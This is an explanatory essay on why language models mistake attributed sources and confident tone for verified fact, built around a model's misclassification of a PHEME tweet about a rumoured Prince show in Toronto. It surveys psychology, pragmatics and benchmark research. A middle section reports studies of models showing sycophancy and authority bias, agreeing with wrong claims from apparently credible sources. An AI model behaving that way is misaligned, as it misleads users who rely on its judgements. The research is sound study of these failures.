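# Why language models mistake named sources and confident wording for verified fact

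## What is the error, and what does one case of it look like?

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. People now ask these systems to judge claims, such as whether a news story is genuine or a social media post is only a rumour. The systems sometimes mistake signs of reliability, such as a named source or confident wording, for proof that somebody has checked the claim.

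One example involves a tweet from November 2014: "Security at Massey Hall tells CP24 there is NO Prince show". Massey Hall is a concert hall in Toronto, CP24 is a local news channel, and people online were saying that the American singer Prince was about to play a secret show at the hall. The tweet comes from PHEME, a dataset of Twitter posts about nine news events. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, describe how journalists who had followed the events later sorted the posts into rumours and non-rumours. This one is labelled "rumour". Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RAAR*, a study of misinformation detection, gave the tweet to a language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the model answered "non-rumour".

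### What the model wrote

The prompt, which is the text given to the model, contained the tweet and one instruction, to classify it as rumour or non-rumour. It did not define "rumour", and the task was "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt included no sample tweets with their correct labels. The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had to supply its own definition. It gave a good one: a rumour is unverified information that spreads among people who don't know whether it is true.

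The reasoning starts from the impression that this sounds like a direct statement from an official source. After the definition, it adds that Prince was a huge artist, Massey Hall is a big venue, and people had been talking about a show. It then treats CP24 as credible because CP24 is a local news station, and concludes that if the venue's own security denies a show, "that's pretty definitive." It also relies on the wording, a flat "NO" without a "maybe" or "I heard something".

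The model then wrote down the right objection, that a text can sound official and still be a rumour, since rumours sometimes "dress up as official statements to seem more believable." But it went on to reason that this claim was specific and that, if there really was no show, the tweet was a factual correction. It ruled out a rumour because it took the denial for a direct quote, given by the venue's staff to a broadcaster. "That's verification right there," it wrote, adding that journalists tend to check with their sources before they publish. It also treated the tone as evidence, because the tweet had no "I heard that" or "People are saying".

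Near the end, the model raised a further doubt, that the security person might have no official standing or the news report might be wrong. It dismissed this, reasoning that nothing in the text casts doubt on the report and that in rumour classification "we usually go by the text's own presentation." Its final answer was "non-rumour".

The question of reliability came up more than once in the model's reasoning, and each time the model used the tweet itself to answer it, which is circular. Anyone could have typed the same eleven words, including someone who had never spoken to a guard or watched CP24. The reasoning also overstated the evidence. The tweet contains no direct quote, only somebody's summary of what unnamed staff told a broadcaster.

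Liu and colleagues say the failure comes from the model's "equating explicit source attribution and declarative tone with factual verification". Source attribution is wording in a text that names the source of its information, here "Security at Massey Hall tells CP24". Declarative tone is definite wording, without hedges such as "might" or "reportedly", and the capital letters in "NO" add to it. Both are credibility cues, features that make a text look reliable. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the text making it, such as by calling the promoter or standing outside the hall that evening to see whether anyone played.

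The diagnosis is the researchers' reading of one transcript. They did not test whether removing the source from the tweet or softening the "NO" would change the answer. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced its answer. Still, the transcript needs little interpretation on this point, because the model explicitly equated a named source and confident wording with verified fact.

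The model's label is weaker evidence of the error than its reasoning. Given only the tweet and no definition, a sensible person might also have answered "non-rumour", since the journalists knew the whole story and the model saw one line of it. (Two other models in the study, whose prompts included labelled examples, answered "rumour".) But that person should not cite "someone told a news channel" as proof that someone had checked.

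### Three questions about one tweet

There are three separate questions about the claim that Prince will not play: whether the text names a source for it, whether anyone has checked it, and whether it is true. The model correctly answered the question about the source, then treated the question about checking as answered too.

CP24's coverage of the day shows how much sources' answers can differ. According to CP24's *Two surprise Prince shows at Massey Hall cancelled*, talk of a show grew after Prince's band 3rdeyegirl posted a message overnight with "Toronto" spelled backwards. Hundreds of fans lined up outside the hall on Tuesday, 4 November. That morning, Massey Hall officials would neither confirm nor deny a show to CP24, but Ticketmaster's website listed a Prince performance there for that date. Shortly before 3 p.m., the concert promoter Live Nation tweeted that Prince would not be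 performing. That evening it apologised for the listing and said the hall had been reserved only for a production rehearsal.

The Ticketmaster page had a named, apparently official source and definite wording, but it was wrong. A reader who trusted it for those two reasons would have joined the queue.

A second false lead had exactly the form that the model took for verification. On Tuesday night, a man outside the hall who called himself a crew member told a CP24 reporter that two planned concerts had been called off. He did not say whom he worked for. His account conflicts with Live Nation's schedule, which had no concert that day, and with band member Hannah Welton's statement that "there was never a show confirmed", quoted in CP24's *Prince's bandmates apologize for confusion around Toronto show*. CP24 did nothing wrong, since it accurately reported what the man had said and made clear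 how little it knew about him. But a report that a man said the concerts were cancelled can be accurate even if the concerts never existed.

The claim in the tweet about security happened to be true, since Prince did not play. People could check it against Live Nation's statement, but that statement was not in the tweet, and the model never received it.

The model's reliance on official sources has some basis. In their survey of the field, *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017) count a story as unverified when it lacks supporting evidence or confirmation from authoritative sources. They also allow for sources with credibility in a particular context, such as eyewitnesses. The security staff of a concert hall might well qualify, and if a reader could trace their statement, it would help confirm that there was no show. But the tweet only reports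 that the staff made a statement, and neither of CP24's two articles mentions it.

In the same survey, Zubiaga and colleagues define a rumour as circulating information that has not yet been verified when it is posted. It may later turn out to be true, or partly or wholly false, or it may never be resolved. Some researchers have used the word only for false stories, which the survey regards as a mistake. Whether a claim is true, false or still unverified is its veracity, and researchers treat determining veracity as a separate task from detecting rumours. *RumourEval 2019* (2018), a shared test for systems that assess rumours, includes a tweet about the death of a hostage-taker in a Paris supermarket siege. The tweet offers no firmer backing than "reports say", and its veracity label is "true".

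### Two errors that look similar

The Massey Hall mistake could easily be called a hallucination, the usual name for a model's inventions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes models that guess when uncertain, producing plausible but incorrect statements instead of answering "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, reports that a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different wrong titles when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

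In the tweet example, the hall, the channel and the denial were all in the prompt, unlike the made-up dissertation title. The model added only the status "verified", which it based on a generalisation about newsrooms. One could call that an invention too, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp, but the two errors call for different checks. Looking up Kalai's dissertation will expose the made-up title, but a reader who checks the model's answer against the tweet will find the source and the flat denial where the model said they were, and may be reassured.

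Sycophancy is the other closely related behaviour. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word loosely, to cover endorsing a user's false belief, praising the user's work, and keeping quiet about its faults. In their scheme, sycophancy always concerns either the user's positions or the user as a person. The prompt in the Massey Hall case expressed no opinion, so the only person the model could have agreed with was the unknown author of a tweet, who was not the user.

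It is less clear whether the two failings share a cause. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that they largely do. They argue that a model revises its answers based on whatever its prompt contains, and that it agrees with a mistaken user because it gives a bare assertion too much weight. They tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, and found that a false claim changed answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would not see the answer made little difference, which weakens the idea that they were trying to please the user.

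Kumar and Chopra (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They looked inside several models for the patterns of activity that accompany an endorsement from a "verified source" and those that accompany an endorsement from the user. In three model families, suppressing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, while suppressing the user pattern had a much smaller effect.

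These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Kumar and Chopra found that their two patterns overlap heavily. They suggest, but have not proved, that the models share one general response to endorsements, with a smaller part that depends on who is endorsing. That would be compatible with the common process that Shapira and colleagues describe. It would also mean that a developer who trains a model to resist pressure from its users cannot assume that the model will also question a claim introduced with "police told the BBC".

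### An accurate denial that belongs to a rumour

Prince did not play, so the tweet was right. Why, then, would journalists who knew this class it as a rumour?

Zubiaga and colleagues had annotators group the rumour posts into stories and mark each story as true, false or unverified. Their scheme treats whether a post supports or denies the story as a separate matter, "different from the rumour's truth value". In this case, the story was that Prince would play a secret show in Toronto, which turned out to be false. A post denying it was therefore accurate, but was still grouped under that story.

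*RumourEval 2019* also includes an opposite case from the same event, an excited tweet that Prince is "rumoured to be performing in Toronto today". The sentence is literally correct, since that was the rumour, but its veracity label is "false" because the label applies to the performance.

The model considered this puzzle but resolved it wrongly. Its reasoning was that if there really was no show, "then this is just a factual correction ..." This treats the tweet's accuracy as a reason to exclude it from the rumour. But a correction needs something to correct, and hardly anyone would announce that Prince was not playing Massey Hall unless other people thought he was.

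## What do a named source and a confident tone tell a reader?

The source and the flat "NO" in the Massey Hall tweet are both evidence, so the model had some reason to consider them, but it gave them the wrong weight. The right weight depends on facts that a reader usually cannot get from the text.

### What a quotation is worth

A reader who believes a statement because a source is quoted as saying it assumes that the source really said it, was in a position to know, and was right. If a tweet quotes a guard at the hall as saying "there is no Prince show", the guard may have said exactly that and still have been guessing, because nobody tells the guards about bookings.

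Some invented numbers show how these assumptions combine. Suppose that 90% of quotations like this one are genuine, and that S, having really spoken, is right 90% of the time. (The second figure covers both S's access to the facts and S's accuracy. If S is well placed in 85% of cases and then right 97% of the time, and otherwise does no better than a coin toss, S is right about 90% of the time overall.) Suppose also that quotations which are not genuine go with true claims half the time. The probability that p is true is then

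0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

For a reader who started at 0.5, that is a large and justified change of mind.

Now keep S exactly as reliable, but move the quotation to a place where only 40% of such quotations are genuine. Suppose too that invented ones go with true claims only one time in ten, because people mostly invent sources for stories that have no real ones. The result is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

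Here the named source should make the reader slightly more doubtful of the claim. With these figures for S and the inventions, the quotation makes the claim more likely to be true only if more than half of such quotations are genuine.

A source can make people less inclined to believe a claim. In *Rationality, Pragmatics, and Sources*, a doctoral thesis in psychology, Collins (2017) compared people's reactions to simple claims with Bayesian models, which use the rules of probability to calculate how far a belief should move. People readily treated some sources as "anti-reliable", taking what the source asserted as a reason to believe the opposite.

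The words "Security at Massey Hall tells CP24" look the same whether the right probability is 0.86 or 0.42. To tell which, a reader would need to know who posted them, where, and how often such posts turn out to be true.

By comparison, an independent check that confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones is 19 times more likely to confirm a true claim than a false one. A confirmation turns even odds into 19 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. If the check's errors are unrelated to who wrote the quotation, a reader can also run it after reading the quotation. A confirmation then raises a probability of 0.86 to 0.99 and one of 0.42 to 0.93, so the kind of place the quotation came from hardly matters any more. If the check fails to confirm the claim, 0.86 drops to 0.24.

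A statement from a careful institution can easily be better evidence than a sloppy check. But a check's result depends on what happened in the world, whereas anyone can write a quotation regardless of what happened.

The tweet also involves more than one report, since the guards spoke to CP24 and somebody then tweeted about it. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out that confidence in an original source should fall as the chain of people lengthens, even if everyone in it had good reasons to trust the person before. In the first example, if three people in turn pass on S's remark and each does so faithfully 90% of the time, it arrives intact 73% of the time, and the probability of p falls from 0.86 to 0.79. Ten people repeating the remark don't make up for this unless they came to believe it independently of one another.

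### Easier to check, but still unchecked

When a claim is attributed with "police told the BBC", a reader can call the police or search the BBC's website, while "people are saying" gives no such lead. Fact-checkers can also use the name as a starting point for lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others report about it. But the claim remains unchecked until someone follows up.

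A named source can be evidence even before anyone checks it, if the writer expects that someone will. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) review earlier field studies of rumours and note that accurate ones tend to come with precise sources, such as "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked". Colleagues know John, so they can judge whether he would have heard, and they can blame him if Mary keeps her job. Under these conditions, the rumours that soldiers and co-workers pass around in small groups about their own professional lives are nearly always true. Inaccurate rumours more often come with "everybody says" or with a source nobody present can reach.

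### What confident wording commits a speaker to

Confident wording can be informative for a similar reason. A person who says "the road is closed" has fewer excuses if it turns out to be open than one who says "I think the road might be closed". Vullioud, Clément and colleagues suggest in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a more confident message commits its sender more, meaning that the sender is more willing to accept a penalty if the message proves unreliable. The penalty may be only a worse reputation. Pozzi, Bangerter and Mazzarella (2024) cite several experiments in which people who broke a commitment seemed less trustworthy afterwards.

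In the first experiment of *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021), 427 people read four everyday scenes. In one, the participant has missed a basketball game between the Boston Celtics and the Los Angeles Lakers and asks two brothers how it went. Both brothers say the Celtics lost, but they give different scores, so at least one must be wrong. Each brother either introduces the score with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that", or just states it. Participants rated how much they believed each brother from 1 to 6. They then learned that the Celtics had won, and rated how much they blamed each brother for misleading them.

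Hearsay did badly on belief but protected the speaker:

| Statements compared | Difference in belief | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw" minus "Somebody told me" | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| Flat statement minus "Somebody told me" | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| "I saw" minus flat statement | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Surprisingly, "I saw" gained only 0.25 over no source at all (bottom row), which did not pass the study's threshold for statistical significance. Mahr and Csibra suspected that people were hearing the flat statement as an eyewitness report, so they ran the scenes again with 183 new participants, then gave them fifty sums and a surprise memory test. When participants misremembered a flat statement, they recalled it as "I saw" an average of 86% of the time. In a third experiment, with 159 participants, the figure was 82%.

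Many languages have endings or particles that mark how a speaker came to know something, a feature linguists call evidentiality. Mahr and Csibra cite an atlas listing 166 languages that mark only indirect knowledge, such as hearsay, 71 that mark both indirect and direct knowledge, and none that mark only direct knowledge. Speakers apparently need to mark hearsay, and a listener who hears no marker assumes the speaker was there.

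That assumption is fair in the basketball scene, because the brothers could have watched the game, but much less so for a stranger's post about an event in another city. The experiments also don't establish whether listeners believe a speaker because they can hold that speaker to account, or blame a speaker more because they believed what they heard.

These results suggest that the effects of the two cues in the Massey Hall tweet don't simply add together. The flat "NO" is part of a report of what the guards said, so whoever typed the tweet vouched only for the guards having said it and could later blame them. Since the guards are unnamed, nobody a reader could identify had clearly staked anything on there being no show.

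A vague "somebody" is weaker than a named authority. Mahr and Csibra note that a doctor may know more about the cause of a patient's symptoms than the patient who feels them. Altay and colleagues tested sources with a claim to inside knowledge. They asked 501 people how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, about a rumour, such as that a bear had escaped from the zoo. The average was 3.43 with "A friend told me" and 4.11 with "A friend, whose father is working at the zoo told me". In a repeat with 299 people, the averages were 3.30 and 3.68, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance, but the two studies pooled still showed an effect.

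Collins tested the theory that hedging protects a speaker's reputation and found no support for it. If that holds generally, a speaker risks little more by stating a claim flatly than by hedging it, so a listener can learn little from the confident wording. Mahr and Csibra suggest that the type of hedge matters. A speaker who says "I suspect that" is still responsible for the suspicion, whereas one who says "somebody told me" shifts responsibility to someone else.

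### How people use the two cues

The confidence heuristic is the idea that people speak more confidently when they know more, and that listeners do well to follow whoever sounds surer. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both claims in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one. They could talk but couldn't show each other the likenesses. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

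The partner with the better likeness prevailed on 60.94% of trials and the other partner on 31.92%. In a second experiment, with simple shapes in place of faces, the figures were 85.77% and 7.93%. The second experiment's figures somewhat overstate the persuasion, since there were only two shapes to choose from and partners would sometimes have agreed by luck. Still, better evidence made people more confident, and their partners mostly went along with them. A third experiment found similar effects when pairs used instant messages, so the heuristic can work through written words alone.

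All of these pairs wanted the same outcome, as the theory requires. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but the customer has no reason to rely on the dealer's confidence.

Online, a reader often can't tell whether the writer is a partner or a dealer. In two experiments in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, other people's confidence had the most influence on participants who were unsure of their own estimates, although the participants didn't know how accurate those people were. So confidence most influences the readers who are least able to notice when it is misleading.

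Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the classic experiment on sources in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read the submarine article under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Across four topics, opinion moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. The effect varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% with the trusted source and zero with the distrusted one, but on the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist changed opinion slightly more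 than *Fortune* magazine did.

Students learned the facts in the articles about equally well from either kind of source. Four weeks later the difference in opinion change had disappeared, with net shifts of roughly 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the students remembered much of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. People may not fully discount a source even while they have its poor record in mind. In *Source unreliability decreases but does not cancel the impact of social information*, agreement from an incompetent partner raised people's confidence less than agreement from a competent one, but the incompetent partner still had some influence.

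### The case for trusting

It is still reasonable to rely on such cues, because nearly everything a person knows about distant places, past events or medicine came from other people, and nobody has time to check more than a small part of it. Some philosophers go further and hold that trust needs no special justification. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. More recently, Tyler Burge has argued that a person may accept what others present as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

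Sperber and colleagues agree that people trust a great deal but think Reid's picture leaves something out. If people examine a claim only when circumstances call for it, they must already be watching for those circumstances. The researchers call this watching epistemic vigilance, a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation from others. Listeners judge whether the source is both competent and well-meaning, and they compare the content with what they already believe. The researchers liken this to walking down a busy street, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone is paying some attention.

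Experiments disagree on whether people automatically believe what they read. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, people tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that belief came first and doubt later. But it matters little whether a statement about a Monishna is false, and when other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

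On this view, a reader reasons well when they see "police told the BBC" on the BBC's own website and believe it. The BBC has a reputation to lose, the police can complain if it misquotes them, and rival newsrooms can call the same press office. Those facts justify estimating the share of such quotations that are genuine at, say, 0.9. The reader doesn't have to think about these facts, as long as they are true.

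### Where the cues stop working

A named source and a confident tone are often unreliable signs that a claim is true, partly because they are easy to add. Hovland and Weiss changed how readers responded to an article just by changing the name at the end. The same text appeared under both names, so at least one attribution was always false. Altay and colleagues describe a message that circulated in the United States in March 2020 and cited "my military friends up in DC", who had supposedly just left a two-hour briefing. It warned that the president would order a two-week national quarantine within days, but he never did.

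People can also fabricate a source without meaning to. When Altay and colleagues asked people to pass on a rumour from memory, most of those who kept an expert source placed it two steps away ("a friend's father, who's a cop"), often by dropping a person from the chain. The source therefore seemed no further away, however many people had repeated the story. In one of their studies, people lost an expert source in 36.5% of retellings and made one up in 3.1%. A source two steps away is also convenient because it is harder to check. "My father works at the zoo" was at least as convincing, but a listener might know what the speaker's father does.

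Selective quotation is harder to spot, because a reader who checks the quotation will find that it is real. For example, a fire officer might say "We have no evidence of arson, but we haven't been inside yet", and a post might quote only the first half to show that the fire was an accident. The officer did say those words, and they were true, but never said that the fire was an accident.

Choosing among sources similarly weakens a quotation as evidence. If experts are right 90% of the time on some yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently, a reader who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false should become 90% confident in it when one randomly chosen expert supports it. But a writer who wants a supporting quotation might ask five experts. If the claim is false, there is a 41% chance that at least one will support it, and if it is true, at least one almost certainly will.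 Most readers never hear about the other four experts, but a reader who knew about the search should be only about 71% confident, even though the quotation is genuine and the expert is as reliable as before.

A speaker's commitment to a claim is informative only if others can find the speaker afterwards and the speaker minds being found wrong. An anonymous account that posts a falsehood may lose nothing and may even gain an audience. Pulford and colleagues cite research in which people first assumed that confident speakers were accurate, then revised that view once feedback exposed the speakers' errors. A reader who meets an account only once gets no such feedback. Reputation is a poor substitute. Sperber and colleagues observe that people often accept and repeat a reputation simply because others do.

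## What does reading a message in its context add?

A reader can learn something from the Massey Hall tweet without deciding how far to trust it. Even someone who has never heard of the secret show can guess from the denial that others have been talking about one. This is pragmatic reasoning, or using context as well as literal meaning to work out what a speaker is doing with an utterance.

### What is said and what is meant

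The philosopher Paul Grice set out the classic account in lectures in 1967, separating what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it. If a student asks whether an essay was any good and the teacher answers "your handwriting has improved", the teacher implies that the essay was not good.

Grice thought listeners can make this jump because they assume the speaker is cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs and no more, tries to tell the truth, and stays relevant. When a remark seems to break one of these rules, which Grice called maxims, the listener looks for an interpretation that follows it. A remark about handwriting is irrelevant to the student's question unless the teacher is politely avoiding a worse answer.

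Whether a remark is informative also depends on what the people in the conversation already take for granted, which philosophers call their common ground. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines it as information that everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation, that everyone believes everyone accepts, and so on. Two people can therefore know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent one message to both, her visit would be common ground between them. A speaker who treats something as common ground without stating it presupposes it.

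### Why a denial points to a rumour

People use "there is a show" and "there is no show" differently, although the two are symmetrical in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), an affirmative sentence normally introduces an idea, while a negative one normally rejects an idea that somebody relevant has put forward or at least considered. One of its examples, from the linguist Talmy Givón, is "My wife is not pregnant", which would make anyone who heard it without context wonder who had thought she was.

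The same reasoning applies to "there is NO Prince show". It literally means only that Prince is not giving a concert at one hall, which is true of nearly every hall on nearly every night. A cooperative writer would not bother to post that for readers who had no reason to expect a concert. If the writer had a point, the most likely one is that some people do expect a show. The capital letters support this reading, since people often stress a word to contrast it with what somebody else has said.

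Some invented numbers show how strong this inference can be. Suppose that people are talking about a surprise concert at a particular hall on one day in 1,000, and that somebody posts a denial on half of those days. On days without such talk, somebody posts a denial only once in 100,000. The probability that a denial comes from a day with a rumour is then

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.98

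Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the guards, the broadcaster or the person tweeting is reliable.

Evans and Johnson-Laird's obituary *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (2003) describes an experiment on denials that the psychologist published in 1965. People completed a negative sentence faster when it corrected a likely mistake, such as "Circle No. 7 is not red" when all the other circles were red. Wason held that people normally use negatives to correct misconceptions, as in "Mr. Heath is not dead". The faster completions show that a denial comes more easily when there is something to deny, but the experiment did not test whether people who read a denial infer that there was a rumour.

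The inference can also go wrong if a program identifies denials only by looking for "no" and "not". It would misread "If there is no show, let's get dinner", which denies nothing, and "he's in Minneapolis tonight", which can deny a Toronto concert without any negative word. Writers can also exploit the inference by denying something that nobody had suggested. A message to all members that "the treasurer is not stealing from the club" will make some of them wonder about the treasurer.

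### Reports, questions and jokes

Attribution can also signal that a claim is still unsettled. A reporter wouldn't write "police say that Paris is the capital of France", because readers already accept it. If a reporter writes "police say the man fell", readers can infer that the fall is not yet generally accepted, or that the reporter does not want to vouch for it alone. The same words may be used to borrow the authority of the police or to keep a distance from them. If the man died in a police cell and the next sentence gives his family's account, the reporter is more likely keeping a distance.

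An attribution is weaker evidence of a dispute than a denial is, because news organisations routinely attribute even claims they are sure of. But it still counts against the model's reasoning in the Massey Hall case, which took an attribution as a sign that the matter was settled.

A question can spread a rumour without asserting anything. Someone who posts "Is Prince really playing Massey Hall tonight?" can later truthfully say they never claimed he was. But readers still learn that a show is plausible enough to ask about, and some will repeat the rumour as a statement.

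The question "What time is Prince on tonight?" presupposes that Prince is performing tonight. Readers who hadn't heard of a show will often add it to what they take for granted, which philosophers call accommodation. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he accepts it without comment, which is sensible because people know whether they have sisters. A stranger asking when Prince is on has no such knowledge about the show. The reader may still accept that there is one, because "nine o'clock" and "no idea" both leave that assumption unchallenged. To challenge it, the reader has to object to the question instead of answering it.

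A joke can imitate a news report without reporting anything. "My cat, citing three sources in the kitchen, says dinner is late" has a named source, corroboration and a flat statement. In notes on Grice's theory, Cohen (2008) distinguishes violating a maxim quietly, as a liar does, from flouting it so blatantly that the audience is supposed to notice. The cat's owner is flouting the maxim of truthfulness, and the joke depends on readers seeing that the cat said nothing. If the mock source is a politician, readers with no idea what that politician would really say may mistake the joke for a report.

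### "Said" and "knows"

"The guard said that the show is off" and "the guard knows that the show is off" differ by one verb but support different conclusions. A writer can add "but it isn't" to the first sentence without contradiction, but not to the second, because nobody can know something false. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive.

The difference remains when the sentence is negative. "The guard didn't say that the show is off" leaves open whether the show is off. "The guard doesn't know that the show is off" still presents the cancellation as a fact, but only the writer is vouching for it, since the guard is unaware of it. The writer may be wrong, so "knows" doesn't verify the cancellation.

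*Hearsay or Fact* (Jhang, 2026) reviews research on how people and models handle verbs that introduce a claim. CommitmentBank, a 2019 dataset, records how committed a speaker seems to a claim embedded in a negation, a question, a conditional or a sentence with a word like "might". Also in 2019, Ross and Pavlick used 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs to test when a reader infers p from a sentence of the form "X verbs that p". Both people and BERT, an early language model, tended to infer that p was true, so this tendency is not unique to machines.

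### Disputed is not the same as false

Reading a message in its context can show what its writer is doing by saying it and whether its topic is in dispute, but not whether the claim is true. The examples below all concern the afternoon of the supposed Prince show, though the fans' conversations are invented.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated as confirmed** | After the promoter's statement, fans agree that Prince isn't playing | Before the statement, two fans who trust the Ticketmaster listing discuss which songs he will play |
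| **In dispute** | "There is NO Prince show", while other people insist that there is one | "Prince is playing tonight", while other people deny it |

The claim that Prince would not play was true all afternoon, and the promoter's statement changed only whether people still argued about it. The fans discussing songs had common ground, but it was false. Stalnaker's definition allows this because it requires people only to accept a claim for the purposes of the conversation, which they may do even if they know it is false.

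Context therefore helps more with detecting rumours than with judging veracity. Signs that people are still arguing about a show help identify whether a post belongs to a rumour, which was the Massey Hall model's task. They don't establish whether the rumour is true, so someone deciding whether to join the queue would still have needed to check.

### Do models notice a false presupposition?

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether models object to false assumptions. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience possibly applauded when Janine Wissler, of the Left party, stopped her magic show at the conference of the right-wing AfD, although there was no such show. They put every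 question to three models three times, and human annotators judged whether each answer rejected the false assumption, went along with it, or was too vague to classify.

| Model | Rejected it | Went along with it | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.08% | 9.96% | 5.96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.55% | 50.03% | 34.42% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.44% | 91.51% | 6.05% |

Llama sometimes added details of its own. When a question presupposed that an AfD politician had held a language course at the centre-right CDU's conference, Llama answered that the AfD had taken this badly, and it described the members' criticism.

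GPT-4o rejected 94.33% of the unlikely scenarios, such as karaoke, but only 73.72% of the likely ones, such as giving a speech. Sieker and colleagues note that people, too, accept a presupposition more readily when it is plausible. For example, a stranger can mention taking "my dog" to the vet more easily than "my penguin". The pattern is still a concern for rumours, because a widely believed rumour is more likely to be plausible than implausible. The experiment had no human comparison group, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested.

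A model can also use a shortcut to answer correctly about a presupposition. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) describes a 2022 test of BERT and similar models. The models always recognised that "it is Helena that talked about Cheryl" contradicts "no one talked about Cheryl", but their accuracy fell sharply when the contradiction did not contain the words "no one". They had apparently learned to react to those words. The paper also cites tests from 2023 in which larger models came close to human performance on many pragmatic tasks but remained weaker on humour, which a reader needs to recognise a mock source.

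### Confusing what someone believes with what is true

A person can sincerely believe something false, so whether she believes it and whether it is true are separate questions. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models keep them apart. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release about the published study, gives results for 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a speaker's false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to somebody else ("Mary believes that…"), the drop was only 1.6%. According to the project's online leaderboard, also called *Belief in the Machine*, models lack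 a firm grasp of the rule that people can know only what is true, which separates "knows" from "said".

In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim repeated the first-person task with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. On average, the models' accuracy was higher when X was true than when X was false, by 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher when X was false. That reversal makes sense if the models were judging X itself, since it is easy to agree that someone doubts a claim when the claim is wrong.

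The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. A separate model classified a sample of the answers and found that 42.9% relied mainly on checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. For four expressions, including "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check, and fell to 37.2% when they told them to do so. The models could often report the user's belief correctly, but by default they often checked whether the claim was true instead.

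The question may be part of the problem. People rarely ask "Do I believe that X?" straight after saying that they do, so by Grice's reasoning a cooperative listener might look for another purpose and decide that the user wants X checked. That would help explain why a plain instruction worked so well, but not why the wording of the belief mattered so much, since the question was equally odd each time.

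The models in the belief task made nearly the opposite mistake from the one in the Massey Hall case, because they judged whether the user believed a claim by whether the claim was true. Checking facts more often would help with the tweet but made the models worse at the belief task. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, and all their results come from a single benchmark.

### A Turkish test of source and commitment

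Turkish grammar offers another way to measure how a source affects a speaker's commitment. Past-tense verbs can take the suffix -DI, traditionally for events the speaker witnessed or vouches for, or -mIş, for events inferred or heard about. "Gördü" means "saw", and "görmüş" means something like "apparently saw". Linguists disagree about whether -DI marks direct evidence or is an ordinary past tense that makes the speaker sound more committed.

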